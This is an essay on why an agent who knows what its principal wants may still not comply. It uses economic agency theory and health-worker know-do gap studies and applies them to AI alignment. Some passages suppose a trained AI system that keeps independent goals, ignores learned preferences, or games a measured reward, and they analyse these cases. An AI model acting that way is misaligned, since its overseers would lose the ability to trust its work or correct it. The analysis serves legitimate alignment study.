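# Why knowing what a principal wants does not secure an agent's compliance: evidence from organisations and its bearing on AI alignment

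## The claim and the argument for it

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence systems act as people want them to. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) gives the usual wording, that systems should act in accordance with "human preferences, values, or intentions". Much of the technical work consists of collecting people's judgements as data about those preferences and training systems on them. But people in organisations often know what their employers want and do something else. This is an old objection to the idea, which the technical work has encouraged, that alignment is essentially a matter of finding out what people want.

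In a made-up but ordinary case, a supermarket manager wants the staff who pack online orders to take milk from the back of the shelf, where the dates are latest. One packer can state the rule word for word and has explained it to new staff. On a busy evening, with nobody watching, he takes the carton at the front because reaching to the back forty times a shift is tiresome and he wants to leave on time. He would learn nothing if the manager repeated the rule or wrote it out in more detail.

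Economists call the manager here the *principal*, the person or body for whom someone else does a task. The packer is the *agent*, the person or system that does it. Lawyers make much the same distinction but add control. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, describes agency law as dealing with cases where one party instructs another to act on its behalf and subject to its control. Who counts as principal or agent depends on the relationship. LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, also uses an online grocery order, but with the customer as principal and the grocer as agent. The customer wants fresh food, and the grocer wants to get rid of stock close to its date. LaCroix's other examples include an estate agent who would rather close a sale quickly than hold out for the best price. Such an agent still knows that sellers want high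 prices.

An *independent interest* is anything an agent pursues or avoids that does not derive from the principal's aims, such as the packer's wish for an easier shift and a prompt finish. The standard human examples are leisure and income. A goal that training had left in an AI system would also count if the principal never wanted it there. *Compliance* is acting as the principal wants, including when no one is checking, so a packer who reaches to the back only while the manager stands in the aisle does not comply. *Preference discovery* is finding out what the principal wants, by asking her, watching her or inferring it.

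*Value alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its principal, or people at large, want or value. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, where a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, where it pursues goals consistent with those of everyone it affects. If a developer builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement and keeps running it after learning that it polarises users, the system is directly but not socially aligned. According to the argument from firms, which concerns direct alignment, knowing what a principal wants does not secure an agent's compliance, even when there is only one principal and nobody disputes what they want.

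The principal's knowledge of her own aims is also distinct from the agent's knowledge of them. A manager may know precisely what she wants but never get it across, and a long-serving assistant may know what his boss wants before she does.

### Who holds the view

The published view closest to the one disputed here is the "preferentist" approach, a term from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). For a single principal, it holds that an aligned system acts to maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find the approach dominant in both theory and practice, and *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) still describes it as the dominant technical paradigm. Both works criticise it, largely because they doubt that preferences adequately represent what people value.

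The objection from organisations is different. Even if the principal's preferences are the right target, an agent that knows them may not act on them. Preferentism doesn't imply that it will. "Act so as to maximise" is a condition on conduct, and a system that learned someone's preferences and ignored them would fail it. The claim that alignment *is* preference discovery follows from preferentism only if an agent that has learned the preferences will act on them, and the packer is a reason to doubt that.

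### From wanting to doing in three steps

Korinek and Balwit give a scheme that shows where the assumption sits. A principal starts with actions or outcomes she would like to see. Between those and what the agent really does lie three steps:

1. The principal identifies her goals.
2. She conveys them to the agent.
3. The agent translates them into action.

Things can go wrong at any of these points, and Korinek and Balwit give an example of each failure. If the developer of the recommendation system is dismayed by the polarisation, he identified his goal badly, because he asked for engagement and forgot how much else he cared about. A man on his way to a party at 11 p.m. tells his phone to "call Jon", meaning his brother, but wakes his boss because his brother is listed in the contacts as "Jonathan". He knew what he wanted and failed to convey it. Another developer wants a résumé-screening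 system to be free of racial bias and leaves race out of the data, but the system picks it up from names, addresses and schools. Korinek and Balwit class that as a failure of implementation.

Preference discovery identifies what a principal wants, and it can also convey this to the agent. Inverse reinforcement learning, a method by which a system infers a person's objective from her behaviour, does both at once. But preference discovery does not extend to making the agent act on what it has learned.

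In Korinek and Balwit's diagram, conveying ends in the goals the agent *pursues*. For a machine that runs on an explicit objective, receiving a goal and having it may be the same event, because the programmer writes in the objective that the machine optimises. An employee, however, can know a goal without adopting it. The packer knows the manager's rule, but only as a fact about what the manager wants. His lapse could count as failed conveying, because the goal never became his, or as failed translation, because he had the goal and did not act on it. The diagram does not settle which. In either case, more information about the manager's wishes would not correct the lapse.

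Some of the disagreement is verbal. Korinek and Balwit note that people often use "AI alignment problem" for conveying alone, or for identifying and conveying together, and keep "AI control problem" for the wider question of whether the system's actions are desirable. People who use the terms that way will find the reduction to preference discovery fairly natural. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano 2018), by contrast, calls a system A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do", and leaves the problem of working out what the right thing is outside the definition. On this usage the reduction is false whatever the evidence from organisations shows, because learning more about H makes A a more useful assistant but no better aligned. Apart from terminology, the remaining question is whether a system that knows what its principal wants will do it.

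### The argument

1. Managers usually know what they want done.
2. Employees usually know it too.
3. Many employees still do not comply.
4. So knowledge of what the principal wants, whether the principal has it or the agent or both, is not sufficient for compliance.
5. So value alignment does not reduce to preference discovery.

As the argument stands, line 4 does not follow from lines 1 to 3. In a workforce of a thousand, nine hundred might know what the managers want and a hundred might not comply. Lines 1 to 3 could all be true even if the hundred who fail to comply are the same hundred who never knew, and knowledge would then appear sufficient for compliance. The argument needs the *same* people to know and not comply. One such person is enough logically, but there must be a good number for the conclusion to matter. The useful evidence therefore measures knowledge and conduct in the same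 individuals, or shows someone breaking a standard that he had just stated correctly.

The step from line 4 to line 5 relies on two further assumptions. The first is that an aligned system must comply, which is hard to dispute if alignment is to have any bearing on what a system does. The second is that preference discovery provides only knowledge. A given method of learning preferences might also make the system act on them, but then the method does more than discover preferences, and the additional part secures compliance.

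The agent still needs to know what the principal wants. LaCroix gives a toy case in which the principal picks a number and both receive a payoff if the agent guesses it. Their aims are identical, but the agent will usually guess wrong. He also cites a result from the economists Laffont and Martimort. In their model, if the agent has no private information, the principal can write a contract that controls him completely, even when their objectives conflict. LaCroix concludes from these two points that principal-agent problems are fundamentally problems of unequal information, and only secondarily of conflicting values.

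LaCroix's point does not contradict line 4, because the two use "information" in different senses. In the contract result, the information that matters is what the principal knows about what the agent can do and is doing. A manager who saw every carton leave the shelf could dock the packer's pay for each one he took from the front, even though neither of them would know any more than before about what she wants. LaCroix's point does refute the broader claim that alignment is not an information problem of any kind, but the argument from firms does not support that claim.

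### How strong a claim the packer refutes

The claim that "alignment reduces to preference discovery" can be bold or fairly modest, and the packer example counts against some versions more than others.

In its strongest form, the claim is that any agent who learns what the principal wants will do it. A single employee who knows what the firm wants and doesn't do it is enough to refute this. Few people defend the claim explicitly. More often it is an unstated assumption behind the idea that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would be clever enough to see what people meant. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long worked on the risks of advanced AI, answered that idea in its 2017 technical agenda with an example from biology. People who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction do not turn against contraceptives as a result.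 *Wouldn't AI recognize our intrinsic moral worth?*, a page from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, uses the example of serial killers, whom no number of ethics lectures will change. The packer is a better counterexample than either because he is an ordinary person who accepted the job, whereas natural selection never delegated anything to anyone and serial killers are rare and strange.

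A narrower version of the claim holds that knowing what the principal wants is enough to secure compliance from an agent built to serve. Designers of assistance games, models in which a machine is rewarded according to the human's objective but must learn what it is, have something like this in mind. The packer is not a counterexample, because nobody built him to serve the manager. To apply the evidence from firms to this version, one has to argue either that trained AI systems acquire something that works like an independent interest, or that building an agent to serve is itself the unsolved part. If "built to serve" just means "does whatever it knows the principal wants", the claim is true by definition, but that does not show whether anyone can build such an agent.

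Korinek and Balwit see a smaller difference between firms and AI laboratories. They regard an employer as a principal who has little power to alter the agent's architecture and so uses incentives as a workaround, much as programmers work around the limits of the software libraries they depend on. People do sometimes "reprogram" each other, as when parents instil goals in children, or managers and military leaders try to inspire the people under them. If Korinek and Balwit are right, a firm and an AI laboratory differ in how much control the principal has over the agent's goals, and how much control a laboratory has is an empirical question.

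The most modest version is that finding out what people want is the hardest part of the work. Someone can accept everything about the packer and still think that dealing with motives is necessary but routine compared with working out what humans value. A counterexample shows that some work remains after we know what people want, but not how much.

Writers disagree about how much of the alignment problem remains once an AI knows what people want. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, notes that someone can fail to follow an instruction because it was badly specified or because he does not want to obey it. He argues that MIRI's writers once expected both problems to be hard for AI, and that GPT-4, then a recent OpenAI language model, was evidence that specification is easier than they had expected. He thinks GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad with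 close to an average person's accuracy, and could give its answers in a form people could read. He does not claim that GPT-4 cared about good outcomes. In what he admits is a caricature, he describes his opponents as believing that pointing an AI in a chosen direction is "like 99% of the problem".

Both camps assume that knowing what a principal wants is not enough to secure compliance. They disagree about how much of the difficulty lies in knowing and how much in complying, and about who said what and when. If Barnett is right that finding out what a principal wants has become the easier half, then the claim that it is the hardest part is doubtful, whatever happens in firms. Evidence from firms would count against that claim only if we knew what share of organisational failures came from people who did not know what was wanted, rather than from people who knew and did not act, and had some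 reason to expect a similar split in machines.

### Where each premise is weak

The premise that managers know their own aims is open to question. Korinek and Balwit point out that human goals are often amorphous and hard to express, and people pursue several at once, sometimes in ways that no single ranking of outcomes would fit. *Constructive Alignment* adds that preferences change over time. The supermarket manager wants late dates in the orders, but presumably she also wants little waste. The cartons at the front will go sour if nobody takes them, so the packer who took them may have done her a favour. There may also be more than one principal. In a firm, the owner, the manager and the customer need not agree, and LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, treats the question of whose objectives matter as a separate source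 of misalignment.

Employees may not know the aims when managers cannot put them into words. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) lists a principal's inability to articulate her preferences as a source of misalignment separate from any difference in preferences. It cites findings by Imas and colleagues (2025) that people vary considerably in how well they can tell an AI agent what they want, and that this variation affects the results. A human listener shares more of the context than an AI agent does and should do better. But an employee who can repeat a rule may still not know whether it takes priority when it conflicts with another.

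Non-compliance is difficult to establish from outside. What looks like disobedience may be ignorance, lack of skill, lack of time or contradictory orders, and people who do slack have reason to hide it. Theory cannot establish how often agents disobey, so cases have to be counted. Kolt's statement that the agent "invariably has different incentives to the principal" is a premise of agency theory, and a person can have different incentives without acting on them. LaCroix's grocer and estate agent are hypothetical examples.

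A separate doubt is whether the argument extends from firms to AI. LaCroix himself holds that human agents bring their own values to the job and artificial agents do not. The packer took the front carton because his arms were tired and he wanted to go home. Anyone who extends the argument to a trained system has to show what in the system would play the role of those motives.

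## Why an agent who knows the aim may not serve it

Economists model organisations in two ways, and only the second allows for the packer who knows the milk rule and ignores it. In team theory, everyone wants the same thing and people differ only in what they know. In agency theory, the agent knows what the principal wants but has his own aims, and the principal cannot fully see what he does.

### Organisations as teams

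The economist Jacob Marschak began team theory in the 1950s and developed it with Roy Radner over the next two decades. In *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, Marschak (1955) described it as a first step in the scientific study of organisations, limited to "a particularly simple form" of them. Radner (2018) defines a team as a group of decision-makers who share interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may base them on different information.

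Two depot managers in a delivery firm would form a team if both wanted only the firm's profit. Each sees the orders at one depot and decides how many vans to send out. They can still do badly because neither knows the other's orders. They may both send a van to the same street, for example, which a phone call would prevent. Team theorists ask who should find out what, whom they should tell, and what rule each should follow given what they know. If both managers knew everything relevant, including what the other was doing, they would choose whatever was best for the firm.

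Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, pointed out that the standard team problem has no incentive problem because the members' interests do not conflict. But in real organisations, he thought, employees far down the hierarchy may have objectives quite different from the organisation's, particularly when its leaders know too little to monitor them. He therefore looked for pay rules that would make self-interested employees behave as if they formed a team.

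The claim that alignment reduces to preference discovery is roughly right for a real team, in which the agent already shares the principal's objective. Such an agent only needs to learn what that objective requires. An assistance game is a team problem in this sense.

### Organisations as bargains

In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) instead consider a principal and an agent who each try to maximise their own utility. They argue that such an agent will probably not always act in the principal's best interests. Their epigraph is a passage in which Adam Smith compares company directors to a rich man's stewards, who regard attention to small matters "as not for their master's honour" and readily excuse themselves from it.

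Jensen and Meckling divide the cost of an agency relationship into three parts. The first is what the principal spends on monitoring, which includes setting budgets and operating rules as well as watching the agent. The second is what the agent may spend on "bonding", or guaranteeing that he will not harm the principal or will compensate her if he does. The third is the residual loss, which is what the principal still loses because the agent's decisions are not the best ones for her. None of the three is the cost of finding out what the principal wants. Jensen and Meckling thought agency costs arose in every cooperative effort.

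*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979) gives the problem its standard mathematical form. The agent chooses an action, usually called effort, which together with luck determines the output. The principal sees only the output and pays the agent according to it. The agent likes pay and dislikes effort, while the principal gains from that effort, so their objectives differ from the start. *The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) calls this a hidden-action problem. The more common name, moral hazard, comes from insurance, where a fire policy can make its holder less careful about fire.

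In this model, the principal and agent "know each other's utility functions", as Holmström (2016) remarks in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*. The agent therefore knows what the principal wants, and the principal knows the agent's aims well enough to forecast how hard he will work under any contract she might offer, even though she never sees him work.

In one of Holmström's 1979 examples, a repairman's effort increases the average time a machine runs before it breaks down again, but the machine's owner can observe only how long it runs. With the numbers Holmström chose, the repairman would supply effort of 1 if the owner could observe his effort. Under the best contract she can base on running time alone, he supplies one half, even though he knows she would like him to do more.

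Holmström's model assumes that the agent dislikes effort, so we cannot use it to estimate how many repairmen behave this way. But it shows that two people can understand each other's aims perfectly and still have a lasting gap between what one wants and what the other does.

### A condition for compliance

A short inequality separates what knowledge contributes from what it does not. It is a stripped-down version of a constraint found throughout agency theory, that the agent must find the desired action at least as good for himself as the alternatives. It has five quantities:

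- *G* is what the principal gains if the agent complies.
- *a* is the weight the agent gives to that gain, compared with a gain of his own.
- *p* is the chance that the principal detects non-compliance.
- *L* is what the agent loses if she does.
- *c* is what the agent gives up by complying.

An agent who complies gives up *c*, but he also counts *aG* as a benefit, because he cares to that extent about the principal's gain. An agent who does not comply keeps *c* and faces an expected loss of *pL*. Complying is at least as good for him when *aG* − *c* ≥ −*pL*, or

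*aG* + *pL* ≥ *c*

This assumes that the agent cares only about average results, that nobody punishes him by mistake, and that he complies when he is exactly indifferent.

The agent's knowledge of what the principal wants affects only *G*, which is multiplied by *a*. If *a* and *p* are both zero, the left-hand side is zero however large *G* is, and any positive *c* is enough to stop him complying. If his manager tells him exactly how much good dates on the milk matter to her customers, his estimate of *G* will be more accurate, but the left-hand side will still be zero.

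For many people *a* is not zero, though agency theorists often set it to zero for simplicity. Arrow discusses doctors, who fit the definition of an agent almost perfectly, since patients cannot check how diligent they are. Agency theory suggests that doctors' fees should depend on how their patients fare, but they do not. Arrow thinks that the ethics doctors learn in training enforce much of their professional responsibility, with some help from formal punishments and reputation. Such ethics would raise *a*, whereas having a reputation to protect increases *L*. According to Arrow, the economic models of his day left out these social rewards and penalties, among other things.

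It is also possible for *c* not to be positive. *Multitask principal–agent analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) allows for workers who enjoy their work up to a certain amount. Within that range the worker does not mind how he divides his effort and is willing to follow the principal's preference, so knowing what she wants is enough. This assumes that an indifferent agent does what the principal would like, which is plausible for most employees. Much of the dispute over AI agents is about the value of *c* for them.

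### Two failures with the same report

Suppose an employee writes a report for a fixed wage. Careful work is worth 100 to the firm and careless work 60, so *G* is 40. Taking care requires extra time and trouble, which the employee values at 10. Care would make the two of them 30 better off in total, but the firm would get the 40 and the employee would bear the 10. If he gives the firm's gain no weight and nobody checks his work, he will be careless even if he knows all these figures.

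Now suppose the firm dismisses people it catches, and that losing the job would leave him 40 worse off. With *a* still at zero, he takes care only if 40*p* ≥ 10, so the firm must catch at least one careless report in four. With no monitoring, he takes care only if 40*a* ≥ 10, which means he must value the firm's gains at a quarter or more of his own. The two effects add together, so if *a* is 0.1, his concern for the firm supplies 4 of the 10 and a detection rate of 0.15 supplies the other 6. In field tests of monitoring, researchers in effect change *p* and observe what employees do.

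Monitoring also costs money. If the firm spends 15 per report to reach a detection rate of 0.25, it is still 25 better off. If monitoring costs 50 per report, the firm does better to tolerate careless work and accept a loss of 40, which Jensen and Meckling call the residual loss.

In the team version, the employee shares the firm's payoff but does not know whether the firm wants a report on costs or a report on sales. He thinks the two are equally likely. The right report is worth 100 and the wrong one nothing, so whichever he writes has an expected value of 50. Telling him which one the firm wants raises that to 100. A threat of dismissal would add nothing, because he is already doing his best.

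Most jobs combine the two difficulties. If a careless report on the right subject is worth 60 and any report on the wrong subject is worthless, the expected values are:

| | Does not know which report the firm wants | Knows |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | 30 | 60 |
| Careful | 50 | 100 |

Even an employee who is indifferent to the firm becomes twice as useful when he learns which report it wants. Both subjects take him the same effort, so he may as well write the right one. Knowing the subject does not get the firm the remaining 40, which depends on careful work, and careful work takes extra effort. Preference discovery therefore helps with a selfish agent, but only for choices in which he has no stake.

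Knowing what the firm wants can also lead an employee to take care, if he already has some concern for the firm. While he does not know which report it wants, care adds only 20 to the expected value, because half of his careful reports will be on the wrong subject. An employee with *a* at 0.3 counts that as 6, less than the 10 he loses by taking care, so he is careless. Once he knows the subject, care adds 40, which he counts as 12, so he takes care. With *a* at zero, the same information would have left him careless, though an observer who saw only the change in his behaviour might think that information alone had secured compliance.

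### When the principal can see the work

If the firm could see how much care went into each report, it could require care in the contract. It might add 12 to the wage and deduct 12 for every careless report. The employee would then take care, and both sides would gain. Holmström calls an arrangement that penalises the wrong action a *forcing contract*. With *p* at 1, any penalty of 10 or more is enough, and *a* can stay at zero. The employee still wishes he could skip the checking, so his interests conflict with the firm's as much as before, but the conflict no longer affects what he does.

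Laffont and Martimort's contract result therefore implied that a conflict of interest alone does not produce the problem. LaCroix's *Relative Principals* goes further, calling competing incentives "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a principal-agent problem. They are not necessary because a devoted agent can still fail through ignorance. But an agent who knows what the principal wants, and whose concern for her at least matches the cost (*aG* ≥ *c*), will comply even when nobody is watching. A failure like the packer's requires both a conflict of interest and a principal who cannot observe or penalise the agent enough to secure compliance.

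Seeing the action may not be enough either. Both parties may know what happened but be unable to prove it to a court, which LaCroix lists as a separate difficulty called non-verifiability. The principal may also see what the agent did but not know whether it was right, as when a patient watches a doctor write a prescription. Arrow calls this hidden information. Groves considers the familiar scheme in which a worker is paid his wage for making the correct decision and fired for making any other. It solves the incentive problem completely if the head of the organisation knows what every employee decided and what each should have decided, but Groves thinks it quite unreasonable to expect this in a complex organisation. Korinek and Balwit observe that people often delegate because the agent knows more or has more time, and that he needs some discretion for them to benefit. A camera over the milk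 shelf would be enough to supervise the packer, but it would be much less useful for supervising a surgeon or a head of research.

A principal can sometimes close the gap without watching the agent. Holmström explains in his lecture that if the agent does not mind risk, the principal can in effect rent him the business. The report writer would pay the firm a fixed fee and keep the full value of his report, so care would bring him 40 and cost him 10. Profit-sharing is a milder version, in which pay supplies the weight *a* that loyalty does not. In Groves's model any positive share works, because employees care only about their pay and good decisions take them no more effort than bad ones. He concedes that larger shares would probably motivate people more. Where care has a cost, the share must cover it, so the report writer needs at least a quarter of the proceeds.

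Firms cannot usually turn employees into owners, because the employees would then have to bear the owner's risk. Arrow gives the example of a tenant farmer. If the farmer paid a fixed rent, he would have the strongest reason to work hard, since he would keep every extra bushel, but he would also bear the whole loss from bad weather or low prices. He is too poor to bear that loss, so he and the landlord share the crop and accept that he has less incentive to work.

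A firm can also catch carelessness only rarely but punish it severely. If only careless work can lead to a penalty, Holmström notes, even a small chance of detecting it is nearly as good as seeing everything. A detection rate of 1 in 100 would be enough to make the report writer take care if the penalty were 1,000. But he may not have 1,000 to lose, and careful work sometimes goes wrong too. Suppose the firm penalises an employee whenever a client complains, and clients complain about 50 per cent of careless reports and 30 per cent of careful ones. Taking care then reduces his chance of a penalty by only 20 percentage points, so the penalty must be 50, rather than the 20 that would be enough if clients never complained about careful work. An employee who always took care would lose an average of 15 per report for things that were not his fault. He would want higher wages to make up for this,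 and more still if he disliked risk. This trade-off between motivating the agent and exposing him to risk is the central subject of the basic agency models.

### Tasks that nobody can measure

Most jobs have several parts, some much easier to measure than others. Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss the debate over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing in favour of the narrow skills tested. A factory worker on piece rates faces a similar choice, since he can produce more pieces by letting quality slip or abusing the machine.

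In the model, the agent divides a certain amount of attention among several tasks. How much the work tires him depends only on the total, not on how he divides it. The principal can reward only what she can measure. Both know how much each task is worth to her.

Suppose an employee drafts reports and checks them. He will happily work eight hours a day and does not mind how he divides them between the two tasks. The value of his day to the firm is the hours he spends drafting multiplied by the hours he spends checking, so neither task is useful without the other. On a fixed wage he does as the firm would like, four hours of each, and the day is worth 16. Then the firm, which can count drafts but cannot see checking, offers a bonus for each draft. Every hour of checking now costs him the bonus he could have earned by drafting. He drafts all day, and may even stay late to draft more, and the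 value of his work falls to zero. He has known the firm's formula from the start, but the bonus raised *c*, the cost to him of checking, from zero.

Holmstrom and Milgrom model an owner who hires a home-improvement contractor. She can measure whether he finishes on time, but not his courtesy or attention to detail, and she regards a job done with no attention to detail as worthless. They prove that, among pay schemes that combine a fixed fee with a bonus proportional to measured performance, the best sets the bonus for punctuality at zero. This holds even if the contractor does not mind risk, so the reason is not that bonuses make his income uncertain. The result depends on his being willing to do some work without a bonus, and it leaves out any weight he gives to the owner's satisfaction. A contractor who took enough pride in his work would keep up the detail despite a bonus for speed.

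The supermarket could easily make the same mistake. If it paid packers by the number of items they packed per hour, reaching to the back of the shelf would take effort and reduce their pay. More packers would take the front carton, including some who used to follow the rule, even though they would all know that the manager cared about the dates.

Rewarding a measure can also lead agents to do things of no value to the principal. In a variant in Holmström's lecture, the agent can raise measured output either by doing the real work or by manipulating the measure. He may have moral objections to manipulation, but if the principal rewards the measure strongly enough, he will do some of it anyway, and she will be paying for nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography pupils answers to statewide tests of basic skills to improve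 her own performance rating, although she almost certainly knew that this was not what the tests were for.

A principal who cannot measure an important task can still make competing tasks less attractive by paying less for them or forbidding them. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why a salesperson on commission can reasonably have more freedom to run private errands during working hours than an office worker on a fixed wage. The employer relies on rules about how the office worker spends time because there is no commission to give that worker a reason to get back to work.

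## Separating ignorance from unwillingness: the know-do gap

Holmström assumes that his repairman knows what the machine's owner wants. With real workers, someone has to check both what they know and what they do. Health researchers have done so in several countries, because the results bear on whether training will improve care. The World Bank and two other large donors fund short training courses far more often than any other kind of programme to support health workers, according to *The know-do gap in sick child care in Ethiopia* (Gage, Kruk and colleagues, 2018). Courses should help if patients get poor treatment because health workers do not know what good treatment is, but they will help much less if the workers already know.

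The *know-do gap* is the difference between what people show they know they should do and what they do.

### Testing and watching the same worker

Researchers test a health worker's knowledge with a vignette, in which an interviewer describes or plays an imaginary patient and asks the worker what he would do. *Know-do gaps in the clinical management of childhood illness* (Clarke-Deelder, Amor Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) draws on vignettes in three formats. In Nigeria, interviewers asked open questions and wrote down the answers. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), they read out a list of treatments and the worker said which he would give, which is easier than answering open questions. In Burundi, they revealed facts such as the child's temperature only to workers who asked for them.

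The simplest way to measure practice is to have a doctor or nurse observe consultations with a checklist. But people tend to work better when somebody is watching (the Hawthorne effect). The observer also cannot be sure what is wrong with the patient and usually has to accept the health worker's own diagnosis.

Standardised patients avoid both problems. They are local people whom researchers train to present the same illness in the same words to many health workers. The workers agree in advance to a visit in the following months, but don't know during the visit that the patient is acting. Kwan, Daniels and colleagues (2019) explain in *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research* that researchers know the right treatment because they invented the illness. The method doesn't work for conditions with visible signs, such as injuries or pregnancy, and so far researchers have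 validated it only for single visits. Few health workers detect the actors. In a Chinese study, 4 per cent later said they had suspected a patient of acting.

### Dividing the failures

With both measurements for the same worker, every consultation falls into one of four cells:

| | Gives the recommended treatment | Does not give it |
|---|---|---|
| **Named it in the test** | Knows and does | Knows and doesn't do |
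| **Did not name it** | Doesn't know and does | Doesn't know and doesn't do |

All the non-compliance is in the right-hand column. Clarke-Deelder and colleagues attribute the cases in its bottom cell to ignorance and call those in its top cell the know-do gap. In the DRC, 131 of the 612 children with a malaria diagnosis and treatment records did not get a malaria drug. More than three-quarters of those 131 had seen a health worker who named the right treatment in the test. The same table would work for any agent, including an AI model, whose knowledge and conduct someone can check separately.

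Many researchers use "know-do gap" for a cruder measure, the average score in the test minus the average score in practice. This can differ a good deal from the share of workers who know what to do but don't do it. Suppose 75 of 100 health workers know a treatment and 74 give it. If 74 of the 75 who know it give it, only one worker knows and doesn't act. But if the 25 who don't know it give it anyway, all 26 who fail to give it know it. The averages are the same in both cases, but ignorance explains 25 of the 26 failures in the first and none in the second.

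### Sick children in three African countries

Clarke-Deelder and colleagues matched 852 health workers' knowledge tests to observations of 2,212 visits by sick children in Burundi, the DRC and Nigeria. They counted a treatment as correct if a child with malaria got a malaria drug, a child with pneumonia or another severe respiratory infection got an antibiotic, and a dehydrated child got rehydration solution or a drip. The data date from 2013 to 2015, so treatment there may have improved since.

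| | Health workers who named the treatment | Children who got it |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 87% | 76% |
| Pneumonia | 75% | 74% |
| Dehydration | 77% | 51% |

The pneumonia averages barely differ, but the comparison is uneven because nobody tested Nigerian health workers on pneumonia. Only 40 per cent of the Nigerian children with pneumonia got an antibiotic. In Burundi and the DRC, where both were measured, children got antibiotics more often than health workers named them in the test (95 per cent against 81 in Burundi, and 81 against 72 in the DRC). The matched records show a small know-do gap that these averages hide. About 5 in every 100 children with pneumonia in Burundi, and 12 in every 100 in the DRC, went without an antibiotic although the person treating them had named it in the test.

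Ignorance explained between 0 and 40 per cent of the non-compliance, depending on the country and the illness. The zero, for pneumonia in Burundi, is based on a single untreated child, since 19 of the 20 children with the illness got an antibiotic. The 40 per cent, for pneumonia in the DRC, is based on 35 untreated children. The evidence is better for malaria in Nigeria, where 48 per cent of the 183 children with that diagnosis did not get a malaria drug. For roughly four-fifths of those untreated children, the health worker had named a malaria drug in the test. The largest know-do gaps were for dehydration, at 38 percentage points in the DRC and 47 in Nigeria, although these come from only 99 children in all.

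In 5 to 23 per cent of cases, health workers gave the right treatment after failing to name it. Clarke-Deelder and colleagues suggest several reasons. Some people recognise an illness more easily in a real child than in a description. A colleague may have been in the room, or the mother may have asked for the right medicine. Some health workers may also give antibiotics whether or not they think the child needs them. If so, some of the correct treatment was habit, and treating a child correctly does not prove that a health worker was following the guideline.

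### Tuberculosis in China and Senegal

*Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China* (Sylvia, Xue and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2015 study in which researchers sent standardised patients with a persistent cough and fever to clinics and hospitals in three provinces. The researchers counted a case as correctly managed if the doctor ordered a chest X-ray or a sputum test, or referred the patient elsewhere, even if the doctor also gave useless antibiotics. They later tested 243 of the village and township doctors on the same case.

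In the test, 81 per cent of doctors managed it correctly, compared with about 36 per cent in practice. Even without matching each doctor's test result to their practice, these figures imply that at least 45 doctors in 100 knew what to do and did not do it. Since 64 in 100 failed in practice, at least 70 per cent of the failures came from doctors who had given the right answer in the test. *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* (2019), a review of studies from four countries, reports an even larger difference for Delhi, where doctors chose X-rays or sputum tests 62 percentage points more often in the test than in practice.

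Kovacs, Lagarde and Cairns (2022), in *Can patients improve the quality of care they receive?*, ran a similar study in Senegal but also varied how much the patients disclosed. The patients, all thin men in their early thirties, visited 197 rural clinics. In about half the visits, the patient mentioned only a two-week cough and feeling unwell. In the rest, he also mentioned weight loss and traces of blood. Health workers managed the case correctly in 60 per cent of the visits with less information and 76 per cent of those with more.

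When a standardised patient mentioned only a cough, 58 per cent of health workers asked about neither of the other two symptoms. When an interviewer gave the same short opening in a test, 66 per cent asked about at least one. Of those who failed with the standardised patient, 89 per cent managed the hypothetical case correctly, slightly more than the 81 per cent of all who took the test. The test therefore did little to identify who would fail in practice. However, only 119 health workers took it and no more than 63 failed in practice, so the 89 per cent figure is based on a small group.

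Kovacs and colleagues suspect low motivation. Having patients volunteer more symptoms raised correct management by 40 points among health workers who said they meant to leave their jobs, and by only 9 points among the others. But those who meant to leave did not put measurably less effort into their consultations, which fits that explanation poorly. Kovacs and colleagues also mention that most nurses and assistants in such clinics have had no specific training in questioning patients. They can question a patient when an interviewer is obviously testing them, but may not think of it as part of an ordinary consultation.

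### Places where health workers did not know

The Ethiopian results are quite different. Gage and colleagues tested 503 health workers on the steps they should take with a feverish child, from counting breaths to prescribing a malaria drug. On average they named 39 per cent of the steps and carried out 34 per cent in practice. About a third did better in practice than in the test. Ignorance is a large part of the problem here, since someone who did everything the average health worker named would still have left out three steps in five.

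The overall difference was about 5 points, but some individual items differed much more, in both directions. Health workers asked about diarrhoea in 68 per cent of real visits, though only 36 per cent had named the question in the test. But 58 per cent said they would explain how to take the medicine, and only 7 per cent did. The average gap was 1 point for examining the child and 36 points for treatment and advice.

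This comparison is also less precise than the African one above. The survey did not use identity numbers to link tests to consultations, so Gage and colleagues matched people by clinic, job and sex, and dropped anyone without a unique match. The test concerned a child with a fever, while the children in the consultations had various complaints. Because the interviewer had already described the fever, some health workers may have seen less reason to ask about other symptoms.

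*The know-do gap in quality of health for chronic non-communicable diseases* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found that doctors in rural Sichuan also had poor knowledge. Only 17 per cent recognised angina in the test, and 20 per cent did so with a standardised patient. For diabetes, 34 per cent chose a fully correct treatment in each setting. But among those who gave any medicine for diabetes, 95 per cent picked a correct one in the test and only 52 per cent did with the standardised patient. So the know-do gap can vary from task to task within a workforce, and even for a single doctor. The tuberculosis case tests a simple rule that most doctors had learned, so we should not assume that its 45-point gap is typical of medicine, let alone of work in general.

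### Other reasons for the gap

A health worker who knows the treatment but does not give it may be unwilling, unable, rushed or mistaken about something else. The inequality in the previous section applies only if he could have complied and would have had to give something up to do so.

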